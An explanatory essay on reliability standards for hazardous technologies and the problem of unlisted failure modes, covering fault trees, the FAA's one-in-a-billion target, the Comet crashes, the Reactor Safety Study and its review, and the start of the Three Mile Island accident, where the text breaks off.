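# Reliability standards for complex technologies and the problem of unknown failure modes

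## Failure rates and unknown failure modes

A reliability standard for a hazardous technology limits how often the technology may fail in a way that kills people or does comparable damage. Regulators apply such limits to airliners, nuclear reactors and chemical plants, often as a number of failures per hour or per year of operation. Nobody can count the failures of a design that has not entered service, so engineers list the ways it could fail, estimate how often each will happen and add up the results. The total omits any failure missing from the list, and all three industries have had accidents caused by such failures.

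Engineers have long worried about unknown failure modes. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous at a news briefing in 2002, but Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) trace the idea to engineering circles of the 1950s. People who disagree about the safety of advanced AI now draw on the same engineering record.

### Basic terms

A failure mode is a particular way that a part or a whole system can fail. A valve can stick open, stick shut or leak, and each is a separate mode with its own consequences. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for manufacturers seeking approval of an airliner's systems, gives a similar definition. The FAA counts both malfunction and loss of function as failure, so an altimeter that shows the wrong height has failed, just like one that shows nothing.

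A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. The unit is usually the flight hour for aircraft and the reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year) for reactors. Equipment that sits idle until an emergency has a failure probability per demand, meaning per occasion on which it has to work. The FAA averages its figures over a fleet, dividing the number of failures expected over the lives of all aircraft of a type by the total hours those aircraft will fly. A rate of one in a million per flight hour means about ten failures in a fleet that flies ten million hours. For failures that would kill several people and normally destroy the aircraft, the limit is about one in a billion per flight hour.

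Some failures are random. Parts crack, corrode or burn out unpredictably, though the average failure rate across many similar parts may be fairly steady. Analysts commonly assume this rate is constant and estimate it by counting failures in a large population of similar parts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cautions in its guidance on uncertainty that most events in a reactor model are rare, so data are scarce and the estimates can be quite uncertain.

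A design fault, unlike wear, is a mistake in requirements, design or code that is present in every copy of the system from the first day. It does no harm until the conditions that trigger it occur, and replacing the unit with a new one of the same design does not remove it. Engineers can learn very little about design faults from records of worn-out parts.

Engineers usually protect against random part failure with redundancy, providing more than one independent means of doing the same job. Independence is hard to achieve because of common-cause failures, in which one event disables several components that the designers had assumed would fail independently. The event may be a local fire, a fluid leak, the loss of a power supply or a bad reading from a shared sensor. A design fault can also cause such a failure, since two identical pumps have the same design errors. The FAA treats any set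 of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

### Two pumps and a power supply

Suppose an emergency cooling system has two pumps, either of which can do the whole job. Each pump fails once in 1,000 demands. Both run from one power supply, which fails once in 10,000 demands.

Engineers have two standard ways of analysing such a system, and they run in opposite directions. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst takes each component in turn, asks how it could fail and works forward to the effect on the system. If either pump does not start, the other carries the load and the system still works. If the power supply fails, neither pump runs and there is no cooling.

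A fault tree starts from the accident and works back. At the top stands the undesired event, "no cooling on demand". Beneath it is an OR gate, because either of two things would bring the event about: the supply fails, or both pumps fail. Beneath "both pumps fail" is an AND gate, because that branch needs two failures together. At an AND gate the analyst multiplies the probabilities, provided the failures are independent. At an OR gate the analyst adds them, which is accurate enough when they are small:

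$$P(\text{no cooling}) \approx 0.0001 + (0.001 \times 0.001) = 0.000101$$

The pair of pumps alone fails once in a million demands. The whole system fails about once in 9,900, and the shared supply accounts for 99 per cent of those failures. An analyst who left out the supply would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of about a hundred, even with correct arithmetic.

The omission also distorts decisions about what to improve:

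| Design | Failure probability per demand, supply forgotten | Failure probability per demand, supply included |
|---|---|---|
| Two pumps, one supply | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| Two pumps, each ten times as reliable, one supply | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three pumps, one supply | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two pumps, each with its own supply | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 830,000 |

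Adding a third pump lowers the failure probability in the faulty calculation a thousandfold, to one in a billion, but leaves the plant almost exactly as dangerous as before. Adding a second power supply reduces the danger substantially, but the figure in the last row holds only if the two supplies have no common cause of failure, such as a shared basement that can flood or relays with the same design fault.

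Aircraft manufacturers have separate studies for finding such links, and the FAA describes three. One examines the aircraft zone by zone for equipment close enough to damage its neighbours. Another traces the effects of outside events, such as bird strikes and burst tyres, across systems. The third directly checks whether failures assumed to be independent really are. The FAA adds that these studies might reveal failure modes that nobody would otherwise have foreseen.

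### Listed and unlisted modes

The forgotten power supply is a small case of a general difficulty. Let $L$ be the set of failure modes that the analysts have listed and $U$ the set of those they have missed. If failures are rare and any one of these modes is enough to cause the accident, the true failure rate is approximately

$$\lambda_{\text{true}} = \sum_{i \in L} \lambda_i + \sum_{j \in U} \lambda_j$$

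A technology's total failure rate includes failures from both known and unknown failure modes. Analysts estimate the rate from known modes by adding up the rates of the modes they have listed, but they can't do this for modes they haven't identified. A report that gives the known-mode total as the overall failure rate in effect assumes that unknown modes contribute zero.

Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, work this out for the method that space agencies and reactor operators use, in which analysts list accident sequences, estimate the probability of each and add them up. Writing $P_K$ for the probability of failure from known causes, $P_U$ for that from unknown causes and $P_T$ for the total, and assuming that the two groups of causes are independent, they get

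$$P_T = P_K + P_U - P_K P_U$$

The last term only prevents double counting and is negligible when the probabilities are small. On their account, conventional practice is the special case in which the analysts know every cause. They also object to the uncertainty ranges that usually go with such estimates, because the ranges reflect doubt about the numbers for the listed causes but leave out any causes missing from the list. A decision-maker who sees a range may assume that someone has dealt with the uncertainty.

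Everett and Dezfuli propose estimating the probability of failure from unknown causes by comparing the calculated risk from known causes with the overall failure rate of similar systems. Engineers usually have some idea of that overall rate. Launch vehicles, for instance, have never done much better than one failure in 200 launches, so a calculation that puts a new rocket's failure rate well below one in 500 deserves suspicion. In an example with invented inputs, known causes give a failure probability of 10 per cent and experience of similar systems suggests 30 per cent, which puts the probability of failure from unknown causes at about 23 per cent. This correction is sensible, but it does not identify any of the missing failure modes, and if there are no similar systems, the overall failure rate is also a guess.

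The lists are short partly because engineers choose to shorten them. The FAA acknowledges that an FMEA typically covers only the dominant failure modes of each component. Its example of an obscure mode is an intermittent short circuit that disables the monitor meant to detect a fault. An exhaustive part-by-part analysis of modern microcircuits is not feasible. Fault trees are similarly limited, because they include only the faults that the analyst judges realistic, according to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002).

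Not every undiagnosed cause belongs in the second sum. If the pump's failure rate of one in 1,000 comes from counting attempts to start real pumps, it already includes failures whose causes nobody has identified. A broad description of a failure can also cover many unidentified causes. The FAA makes a related point about a system that warns pilots of windshear, a sudden change in the wind. The system's software may be complicated, but its possible failures can be grouped as false alerts, misleading information and loss of the warning. Counts of single pumps do not, however, include events that disable both pumps at once. Everett and Dezfuli write that the scenarios missing from risk assessments typically involve organisational problems or interactions between parts that have little to do with the functions the designers intended.

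The total failure rate from unlisted modes can only be determined empirically. Drawing mostly on spaceflight, *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) estimates that the missing risk in new systems is commonly four or five times the known risk. This figure includes risks that engineers knew about but underestimated, so it overstates the risk from unlisted modes alone.

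### Three claims about safety

"The system is safe" can mean that its failure rate is low, that engineers have dealt with every failure mode on their list, or that the list includes every failure mode, a property called completeness. None of these claims guarantees the others.

The danger from unknown failure modes depends on how often they occur and how much harm they do, so large systems are not necessarily dangerous even if every one of them has had such modes. An airliner might have a dozen unlisted modes, each so rare that it never appears in the life of the fleet, and still have an excellent failure rate. A pump that fails once in 1,000 demands, always for the same well-understood reason, has a poor failure rate but no unknown failure modes. The engineer who added a third pump but forgot the power supply dealt with every failure mode on her list, but the power supply was not on it.

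Regulators ask for a low failure rate and for treatment of the failure modes that have been listed. For catastrophic failures, the FAA asks the manufacturer to show that no single failure can cause them, that each is extremely improbable, and that hidden faults that could contribute do not go undetected for long. In its order on safety risk management, the FAA describes the work as identifying hazards, then assessing and controlling the risk from those hazards. In its guidance for airliners, it also expects manufacturers to use experienced judgment in drawing up the list and to establish the completeness of the analysis in writing. This requires a careful search, but a manufacturer does not have to prove that no other mode exists, and it is hard to see how one could.

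Both regulators plan for incomplete lists of failure modes. The FAA's principles of safe design include margins for "undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions", and the agency will not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion by itself if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The NRC distinguishes risks that analysts knowingly left out from those that nobody has recognised. Analysts can often bound the first kind with a pessimistic calculation. For the second, the NRC relies on other means, such as safety margins. It also relies on monitoring, feedback and corrective action once a plant is running.

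One way to learn a technology's failure rate without a complete list of its failure modes is to count accidents in service. The count includes accidents whose causes nobody predicted. But it is available only after the accidents have happened, and confirming a very low rate beforehand would take more hours of testing than anyone can run.

### Unknown to whom

For comparing forecasts with accidents, an unknown failure mode is one missing from the safety analysis when the system enters service. It can be missing for different reasons. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, distinguishes events unknown to everyone, events known to someone but not to the analysts, and events the analysts knew of but judged too improbable to matter.

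If the operator of a similar plant had already seen a failure, better reporting could have put it on the designers' list of failure modes without new science. If the designers thought of the failure and dismissed it, their judgment was at fault, and a sceptical reviewer might have caught the mistake. Engineers had to rely on general defences alone, such as margins, tests under realistic conditions and close observation in service, only when nobody anywhere knew of the failure.

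A manufacturer may officially dismiss a failure mode as "not foreseeable" if any knowledgeable and experienced person would conclude without hesitation that it would not occur. The FAA then no longer counts it as a failure. The FAA forbids using probability calculations to reach this conclusion, presumably because it is easy to produce a very small number. The standard is strict, but it relies on judgment, and judgments of this kind have been wrong elsewhere. Benjamin and colleagues, for example, class the causes of both Space Shuttle disasters, *Challenger* and *Columbia*, as underappreciated.

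The claim that every large system has had unknown failure modes is much easier to support if "unknown" means missing from the analysis than if it means unknown to everybody. To support the stricter claim, a historian would have to show that no technician, supplier or researcher had foreseen the problem, which is rarely possible.

The size of the system also matters. A small program or device may well be free of design faults, and sometimes people can show that it is. An engineer can try all eight settings of a device with three on-off switches in a minute. The FAA accepts exhaustive testing and direct inspection for simple systems that perform few functions and have few links to others. For complex or highly integrated systems, it regards exhaustive testing as impractical, or as impossible because nobody can determine all the system's possible states. Even a routine that takes two 32-bit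 numbers as input has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying each one once at a billion tests per second would take about 585 years.

A single failure in service from an unlisted cause proves that a large system's list of failure modes was incomplete. Years without such a failure are much weaker evidence that the list is complete, because a system with a few extremely rare unlisted modes would have the same clean record as a system with none.

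## Aviation, 1952–1982: the one-in-a-billion target

The de Havilland Comet, the world's first jet airliner, began carrying passengers on 2 May 1952. On 10 January 1954 one broke up in flight near Elba, killing all 35 people aboard, and on 8 April a second crashed off Naples, killing 21. A British court of inquiry blamed the Elba accident on metal fatigue in the pressure cabin. It could not give a definite cause for the Naples accident because nobody had managed to salvage the wreckage, according to the transport minister's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1955). But the second accident happened at about the same altitude as the first, and about as long after takeoff from Rome. De Havilland had finished a fatigue test of the cabin four months before the Elba accident and concluded that it was safe.

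### The Comet's cabin

Metal fatigue is cracking under repeated loads, each too small to break the part alone. A crack starts at a highly stressed point and grows a little with each load until the remaining material breaks. The first published article on fatigue appeared in 1837, according to *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, a review by the consultancy Aerossurance. A pressurised cabin goes through one loading cycle per flight, expanding slightly as the aircraft climbs and contracting as it descends. The Comet cruised above 35,000 feet, twice as high as other airliners of the time, and the pressure difference across its skin was about 50 per cent greater than usual.

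British rules required a cabin strong enough for twice its working pressure. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin for two and a half times working pressure and tested sections of it to twice working pressure, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). The company believed that a cabin able to survive double pressure would never fail from fatigue at normal pressure, and the Air Registration Board, which set the British requirements, agreed. Because the engineers had considered cabin fatigue and judged that they had dealt with it, the Comet belongs among Aven's cases of events that analysts knew of but considered too improbable to matter.

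Specialists began to doubt this belief around mid-1952, just after the Comet entered service. In July 1953 De Havilland began repeatedly pressurising the front test section, which withstood 18,000 pressurisations before its skin failed at the corner of a window. No Comet had then made more than about 800 pressurised flights, so the margin looked ample.

After the Elba accident the airline grounded its Comets, and a committee of engineers looked for the cause. They considered loss of control, gusts, fatigue in the wing, faulty window panels and fire, and thought fire the most likely. De Havilland's designers did not suspect the cabin structure, because they believed the 18,000 pressurisations had removed any doubt about it. Lord Brabazon, the Board's chairman, wrote that the modifications to the aircraft would cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested". Comets went back into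 service on 23 March, and another crashed 16 days later. It had made 900 pressurised flights, and the one lost near Elba had made 1,290.

The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre, then put an entire Comet in a water tank and simulated flights, pumping up the cabin and bending the wings as gusts would. The cabin failed at a window corner after 3,060 flights, 1,230 of them real and the rest simulated. *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) describes a later tank test on another Comet, using pressure alone. The testers first saw a crack at 5,248 cycles and had to repair it at about 6,000 to stop the cabin from bursting.

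De Havilland had already used its section for strength tests, loading it about 30 times to between one and two times the working pressure. The usual explanation for why the section lasted so much longer is that these overloads permanently stretched the metal at the most highly stressed points, around the window corners. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal sprang back and squeezed those points, so in later cycles they carried less tension than the same points on an aircraft in service.

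The stress figures support this. The court accepted that the stress at the window corners was probably over 40,000 pounds per square inch at normal pressure. Doubling the pressure would roughly double that stress, but the alloy's specification, which Atkinson and colleagues reproduce, guaranteed resistance to permanent stretching only up to about 45,000.

Overloading may not account for the whole difference. The 1953 test also left out the loads that reach the cabin from the wings, and Atkinson and colleagues concluded that such simplifications tend to make a structure last longer in a test than it would in service. Chance also matters, because the fatigue lives of structures built to the same drawings can differ by a factor of at least nine, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's report. A single test therefore reveals little about the weakest aircraft in a fleet. British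 rules of 1956 required a repeated loading test on a complete cabin not previously used for strength tests.

### Assuming that parts will fail

Inspectors would have had trouble catching these cracks in time. Atkinson and colleagues found that by the time a crack was a quarter of an inch long, about 90 per cent of the metal's fatigue life had gone. They could see cracks that short because they knew where to look and had stripped off the paint.

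The Comet's safety had depended on a forecast that the skin would outlast the aircraft. Under the fail-safe principle, designers assume that the part will fail and make sure the aircraft can survive it. Despite its name, a fail-safe part may fail as often as any other. As the FAA applies the principle to aircraft systems, designers must assume that any single element or connection fails during any one flight, however improbable that is, and the result must not be catastrophic. They should also consider further failures on the same flight, including earlier failures that nobody had noticed.

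Redundancy is one way to meet this requirement, but the FAA lists ten others and says that a single method is seldom enough. Designers can also keep systems apart so that one does not damage another, make parts easy to check, or direct the effects of a failure so that it does little harm.

The FAA allows few exceptions to its rule against designs in which a single failure could destroy the aircraft. Apart from failures that count as not foreseeable, it may accept one that would destroy the aircraft only in extremely rare flying conditions. A low calculated failure rate does not justify an exception. If one bolt holds the aircraft together, the FAA will reject the design even if the manufacturer calculates that the bolt will break once in ten billion hours.

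### Where one in a billion comes from

Early safety rules specified particular design features. *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments* (Vincent, 2021) quotes one that required guards on chain sprockets so that the chain could not jam. Such rules worked while aircraft systems were largely independent of each other. In the early 1960s, automatic landing equipment linked many systems together, and Concorde, the supersonic airliner, introduced still more complicated systems. Regulators began to specify the required level of safety and left manufacturers to show that their designs achieved it.

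The FAA credits the one-in-a-billion target to the British aviation authority. In the 1960s its officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that the design of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They concluded that for Concorde, system design should cause a severe accident less than once in ten million flight hours.

That limit covered all catastrophic failures of systems taken together. To check it, a manufacturer would have had to analyse every one and add up the results, which the authority found somewhat impractical. So it assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share. (A failure condition is the effect on the aircraft, such as loss of control, whatever combination of failures produces it.)

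$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour}$$

The FAA adopted this approach in its guidance of September 1982. Its main aim was to stop the growing number of safety-critical systems from making catastrophic accidents more likely.

Vincent gives a slightly different derivation. He starts from about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s and takes a tenth of that, four per ten million, which regulators then tightened to one per ten million because they wanted an improvement. Both accounts reach the same number from inputs that are accurate to within perhaps a factor of a few.

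The assumed number of catastrophic failure conditions, 100, is the least certain figure. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have three times the intended total risk. A condition missing from the manufacturer's list has no share of the intended total.

Less serious failures may happen more often. The FAA now sorts failure conditions into five classes. The lowest has no effect on safety and no limit, and the other four are these:

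| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly reduced safety margins or a much busier crew, possibly some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

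One failure in a billion hours is one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying, and probably no one could test such a claim directly. With redundant systems, manufacturers can instead calculate the rate from failure rates they can observe. If two independent systems each fail about once in 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same one-hour flight about once in a billion flights. This calculation assumes that the systems fail independently, and it will be wrong if one fault can disable both, as with the two pumps and their shared power supply.

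### Nine catastrophes

The limit is low, but it is above zero. Take a successful airliner with 1,000 aircraft in service, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years. The fleet flies 90 million hours. If the design has 100 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes is

$$100 \times 10^{-9} \times 90{,}000{,}000 = 9$$

For any one of the 100 conditions, the expected number of occurrences is 0.09, so there is roughly a 9 per cent chance that it ever happens to the fleet. That fits the FAA's verbal definition of "extremely improbable", a condition that nobody expects to occur in the entire life of all aircraft of the type. Each condition therefore meets the standard, but the fleet would be expected to lose nine aircraft to the 100 conditions combined. The FAA may also accept a calculated rate up to three times the limit because component data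 are imprecise, and if every condition occurred at that rate, the expected loss would be 27 aircraft.

An actual design should do better, since it may have fewer than 100 conditions and many of them will be well below the limit. The FAA says it has left the values unchanged since Concorde because safety in service has been acceptable, with fail-safe design and engineering judgment used alongside the numbers.

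### What the number leaves out

The FAA says the probability values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". They are for evaluating what it calls "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, roughly, failures whose frequency engineers can estimate from data. The original British estimate was that about nine in ten severe accidents had other causes.

The limit applies to systems, such as flight controls and electrical power. The FAA has separate rules for engine parts that burst out of their casings and for structural fatigue, so the limit would not have covered the Comet's cabin. For emergency exits and lighting, the FAA specifies design features or reliability tests instead, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate a probability.

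Crew error isn't assigned a probability either, because the FAA doesn't consider it feasible to calculate how often pilots or mechanics will make mistakes. Instead, the manufacturer consults pilots and other specialists, and tests difficult cases in a simulator if necessary. If the crew can recognise the failure and the response does not overload them, the manufacturer may assume that they respond correctly. The calculation then treats the crew as if they never fail. This assumption about pilots became notorious after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

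### Software

Software does not wear out, so it fails only through design faults. Two computers running the same program share those faults and will usually fail together, so engineers can't multiply their failure probabilities as they do for independent parts. In 1998 an industry working group that advised the FAA raised the concern that methods designed for simpler equipment might not adequately cover highly integrated, software-based systems.

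The FAA's answer is development assurance, a planned process that the manufacturer follows to find and correct mistakes in requirements, design and code. The process becomes more demanding as the consequences of a malfunction become more severe. For software, the FAA recognises DO-178, a standard from the US aviation body RTCA. The standard's five levels run from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety.

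The levels differ, for example, in how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At Level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program permits reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false. A decision with ten conditions may need only 11 tests, whereas testing every combination would take 1,024.

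This is a demanding standard for the code, but a program can pass every such test and still do the wrong thing if its requirements are wrong. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to check that the requirements are complete and correct, which raises the problem of completeness again. Level A software has been through more checks than Level C software and probably contains fewer faults, but nobody can calculate an expected number of failures per hour from the level.

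The manufacturer sets the level early, when it lists each system's functions and classifies what would happen if each one failed. This classification also sets the probability limit. If the manufacturer wrongly rates a catastrophic failure as major, the limit becomes 10,000 times looser and the software also gets less scrutiny.

### Hidden failures and the 2024 rule

A latent failure is one that nobody detects when it happens. A backup valve, for example, may stay stuck shut for months because it isn't needed until the main valve fails. Averages can hide this danger. Suppose that a crash requires both the main system and its backup to fail, that the main system fails once in 100 million hours, and that the backup is already dead on one aircraft in ten. The average crash rate is then one per billion hours, which meets the target, even though a single failure would cause a crash on a tenth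 of the fleet.

US rules did not forbid this until September 2024, when the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) took effect. The agency acted after accidents and incidents that it blamed partly on weak design standards for latent failures. The manufacturer must now eliminate significant latent failures as far as practical, and otherwise minimize how long they can go unnoticed. This requirement does not apply if the system would meet the limits for hazardous and catastrophic failures even with the latent failure already present.

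The rule is stricter when two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that adding more protection is impractical. It must also show that once the hidden failure has occurred, the remaining chance of catastrophe is at most about one in 100,000 per flight hour, and that the hidden failures that could combine with any given second failure have a total probability of at most one in 1,000. The backup that is dead on one aircraft in ten exceeds this last limit by a factor of 100. A backup that breaks once in a million hours would just meet it if mechanics checked it every 1,000 hours.

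The FAA first proposed a limit of one in 1,000 for every significant latent failure. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this would burden manufacturers even where a catastrophe needed four or five failures together. The agency moved the general limit into its guidance and kept it in the rule only for the two-failure cases. This change also brought the US text closer to the European rules of 2020.

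The new rule deals with hidden failures that the manufacturer has identified, using the manufacturer's estimates of their rates. Vincent noted in 2021 that no systematic process existed for checking whether a safety assessment's assumptions stay valid over an aircraft type's working life. Investigators may reopen the assessment after an accident, but he argued for checking it continuously with the data that aircraft now produce on every flight.

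## Nuclear power, 1957–1993: listing every accident sequence

In the 1950s and 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) judged reactor designs without a numerical limit like aviation's one in a billion. Designers chose the worst accident that experts considered believable, the "maximum credible accident", and showed that the plant could go through it without exposing people nearby to too much radiation. For a water-cooled reactor this was usually a sudden break in the largest coolant pipe. Worse accidents, such as a burst in the steel vessel that holds the fuel, counted as incredible, so designers did not have to protect against them.

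This made licensing manageable, since a plant built for the largest break would presumably survive smaller ones. But nobody calculated how likely the chosen accident was, and which accidents counted as credible was a matter of opinion. The method also focused attention on one big failure, even though several small ones together might do as much harm.

In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for Congress the consequences of a reactor losing its coolant if both the emergency cooling and the containment (the sealed building around the reactor) failed. It estimated up to 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The AEC asked experts how likely such an accident was and settled on roughly one chance in a million a year for each reactor, though it conceded that nobody could ever be sure of the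 true number.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to calculate the risk. Some AEC officials hoped to prove that reactors were safe by comparing meltdowns with other disasters, according to a history by the NRC, which took over as regulator in January 1975. Rasmussen's team of 60 worked for three years and published the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known by its document number, WASH-1400. The NRC calls it the first full-scale use of probabilistic risk assessment. The team knew that earlier users of the method had generally produced failure estimates "so small as to contradict common experience".

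Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because its radioactive fragments continue to decay. The heat soon drops to a few per cent of the operating level, but that is enough to melt the fuel if cooling fails. Rasmussen's team looked for two kinds of accident that could melt the fuel. A pipe or valve could leak coolant. Or a "transient", such as the loss of outside electricity, could force the reactor to shut down, and the cooling could then fail. Each plant had about ten transients a year, mostly harmless.

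The team drew event trees to list the possible accident sequences. Each tree starts from an initial failure and branches wherever a safety system either works or fails, so each path through it is one sequence. The team then used fault trees to calculate the probability of failure at each branch.

Take a small coolant leak, with invented round numbers. Suppose such a leak happens once in 1,000 reactor-years and emergency cooling fails on one demand in 100. If the cooling fails, the core melts, and the next branch is whether water sprays wash radioactive material out of the containment's air. Suppose that they also fail once in 100 demands:

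| Emergency cooling | Sprays | Outcome | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not critical | Core survives | 1 in 1,010 |
| Fails | Work | Core melts, sprays remove much of the airborne radioactivity | 1 in 101,000 |
| Fails | Fail | Core melts, more radioactivity can escape | 1 in 10,000,000 |

The fault tree for "emergency cooling fails" might have three causes beneath an OR gate: loss of electric power (one in 1,000), broken or wrongly set pumps and valves (four in 1,000), and operators switching the system off by mistake (five in 1,000). These probabilities add up to one in 100. An analyst who left out the operators' mistakes would halve the estimated frequency of core melts.

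If emergency cooling and the sprays share a power supply, as the two pumps did, the last row of the table is wrong. The two systems would fail together in about 11 of every 10,000 leaks instead of 1. The third outcome would happen about once in 925,000 reactor-years, 11 times as often as the table shows. Rasmussen's team worked hard to find such links.

A real plant has thousands of these paths. The team first analysed many of them with simple, pessimistic assumptions, then repeated the work in more detail for those that seemed to matter. For the individual branches, it used failure data for pumps, pipes and valves, much of it from outside the nuclear industry, and estimates of operator and maintenance errors. Using the failure data usually meant assuming that the equipment was properly designed. The team checked this assumption for a selection of components, but a design fault elsewhere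 would not have shown up in the results.

The total came to about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, or one every 200 years for the 100 reactors the US expected to have by about 1980. The team put the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at a factor of five either way, which gives a range for core melts of one in 4,000 to one in 100,000 reactor-years. It also calculated that most melts would kill nobody outside the plant, and that the 100 reactors were about as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 people.

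Rasmussen's team acknowledged that there was "no way of proving" it had considered every accident sequence. But it thought a serious omission unlikely, because a large release required the fuel to melt and the physical ways of melting fuel were well understood. This is a good argument that the broad categories were complete, since fuel melts only if it produces too much heat or loses too much cooling. But how often cooling fails depends on all the particular ways it can fail, and these can't be listed from the physics of melting alone.

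### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the study's executive summary, which became its best-known part. After Congressman Morris Udall expressed misgivings in a letter, the NRC appointed seven reviewers in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis, including past critics and defenders of the study. Their report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), praised fault trees and event trees and called for the NRC to use them more. The group could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but was sure that the error bounds were "greatly understated".

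One of its examples concerns control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they slide into the core. Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail, when each fails about once in 10,000 demands. If the rods fail independently, the answer is one in a trillion. If in one case out of a hundred whatever stops one rod stops them all, the answer is one in a million. The team took these as lower and upper bounds and used their geometric mean:

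$$\sqrt{10^{-12} \times 10^{-6}} = 10^{-9}$$

The ordinary average of the same two numbers is about one in two million, 500 times higher, and the team had no strong reason to prefer one kind of average to the other. The arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind", the reviewers wrote. They preferred to work from experience. In one test at a US-designed reactor in Germany, the shutdown system had turned out not to work. That was one failure in 659 reactor-years, and with monthly tests such a fault would go unnoticed for two weeks on average. The probability of failure on demand is then roughly

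$$\frac{1}{659} \times \frac{2}{52} \approx 0.00006$$

which is four to five times the WASH-1400 estimate. It rests on a single event, so it is uncertain as well, but at least readers can see where it comes from.

Lewis and colleagues thought mathematical completeness "conceptually impossible", so they asked instead whether the analysts could have missed anything that would at least double the total risk. Some of the group thought several hundred reactor-years should have produced early signs of any such sequences. Nobody had recognised any signs, except possibly a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975. They concluded that missing sequences might multiply the risk by a small factor at most, and probably not by ten. Some also confessed to "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up".

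One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone had established. Experience had established little, because even if the true rate had been one melt in 100 reactor-years, there would have been a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 reactor-years without one. The estimate of one in 20,000 was 200 times lower, and that difference depended on the analysis.

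Even the study's defenders agreed that its error bounds were too narrow. Science Applications, a contractor that had worked on WASH-1400, argued in its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the average risk estimate was most likely 12 times too high, but that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13. Lewis said in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen himself agreed that the study understated the uncertainty.

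On 18 January 1979 the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and stated that it did not regard the overall risk estimate as reliable. Staff could still use the study's method to compare designs or rank accident sequences, but they could not make the study's probabilities the main basis for a decision. This distinction is sensible because an error that affects all the sequences alike leaves their ranking unchanged. However, staff would not give priority to a sequence missing from the study, because it would have no rank.

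The study had already been useful in this more modest way. It had traced much of the core-melt risk in one reactor type to a check valve problem, and the operators of the affected reactors had dealt with it.

### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement, the main pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so losing this supply caused pressure in the reactor's cooling system to rise. Within seconds, a relief valve opened to let steam out and the reactor shut itself down, both as designed.

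The pressure fell again, but the valve stuck open, and coolant kept escaping. In the control room, the valve's indicator light went out. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but the light only showed whether the valve was receiving the electrical signal to open. Backup pumps for the steam generators had started, but someone had left their valves shut, and the operators took about eight minutes to discover this.

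Meanwhile the emergency cooling system had started automatically and was pumping water into the reactor. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor, so they judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank that regulates the pressure and normally contains a cushion of steam above the water. This level was rising, and they had learned in training never to let the tank fill completely, because without the cushion they could lose control of the pressure. So within five minutes they switched off one emergency pump and cut back the flow from another.

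The reactor was losing water, but the level in the pressuriser rose because the leak was at the top of that tank and water flowed up into it while steam formed elsewhere in the system. The main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping a mixture of water and steam, and the operators stopped those too. About two hours and 20 minutes into the accident, somebody stopped the leak by closing a second valve. By then the top of the core had been out of the water for some time. Roughly half of the core melted, but the vessel and the containment held and little radioactivity escaped.

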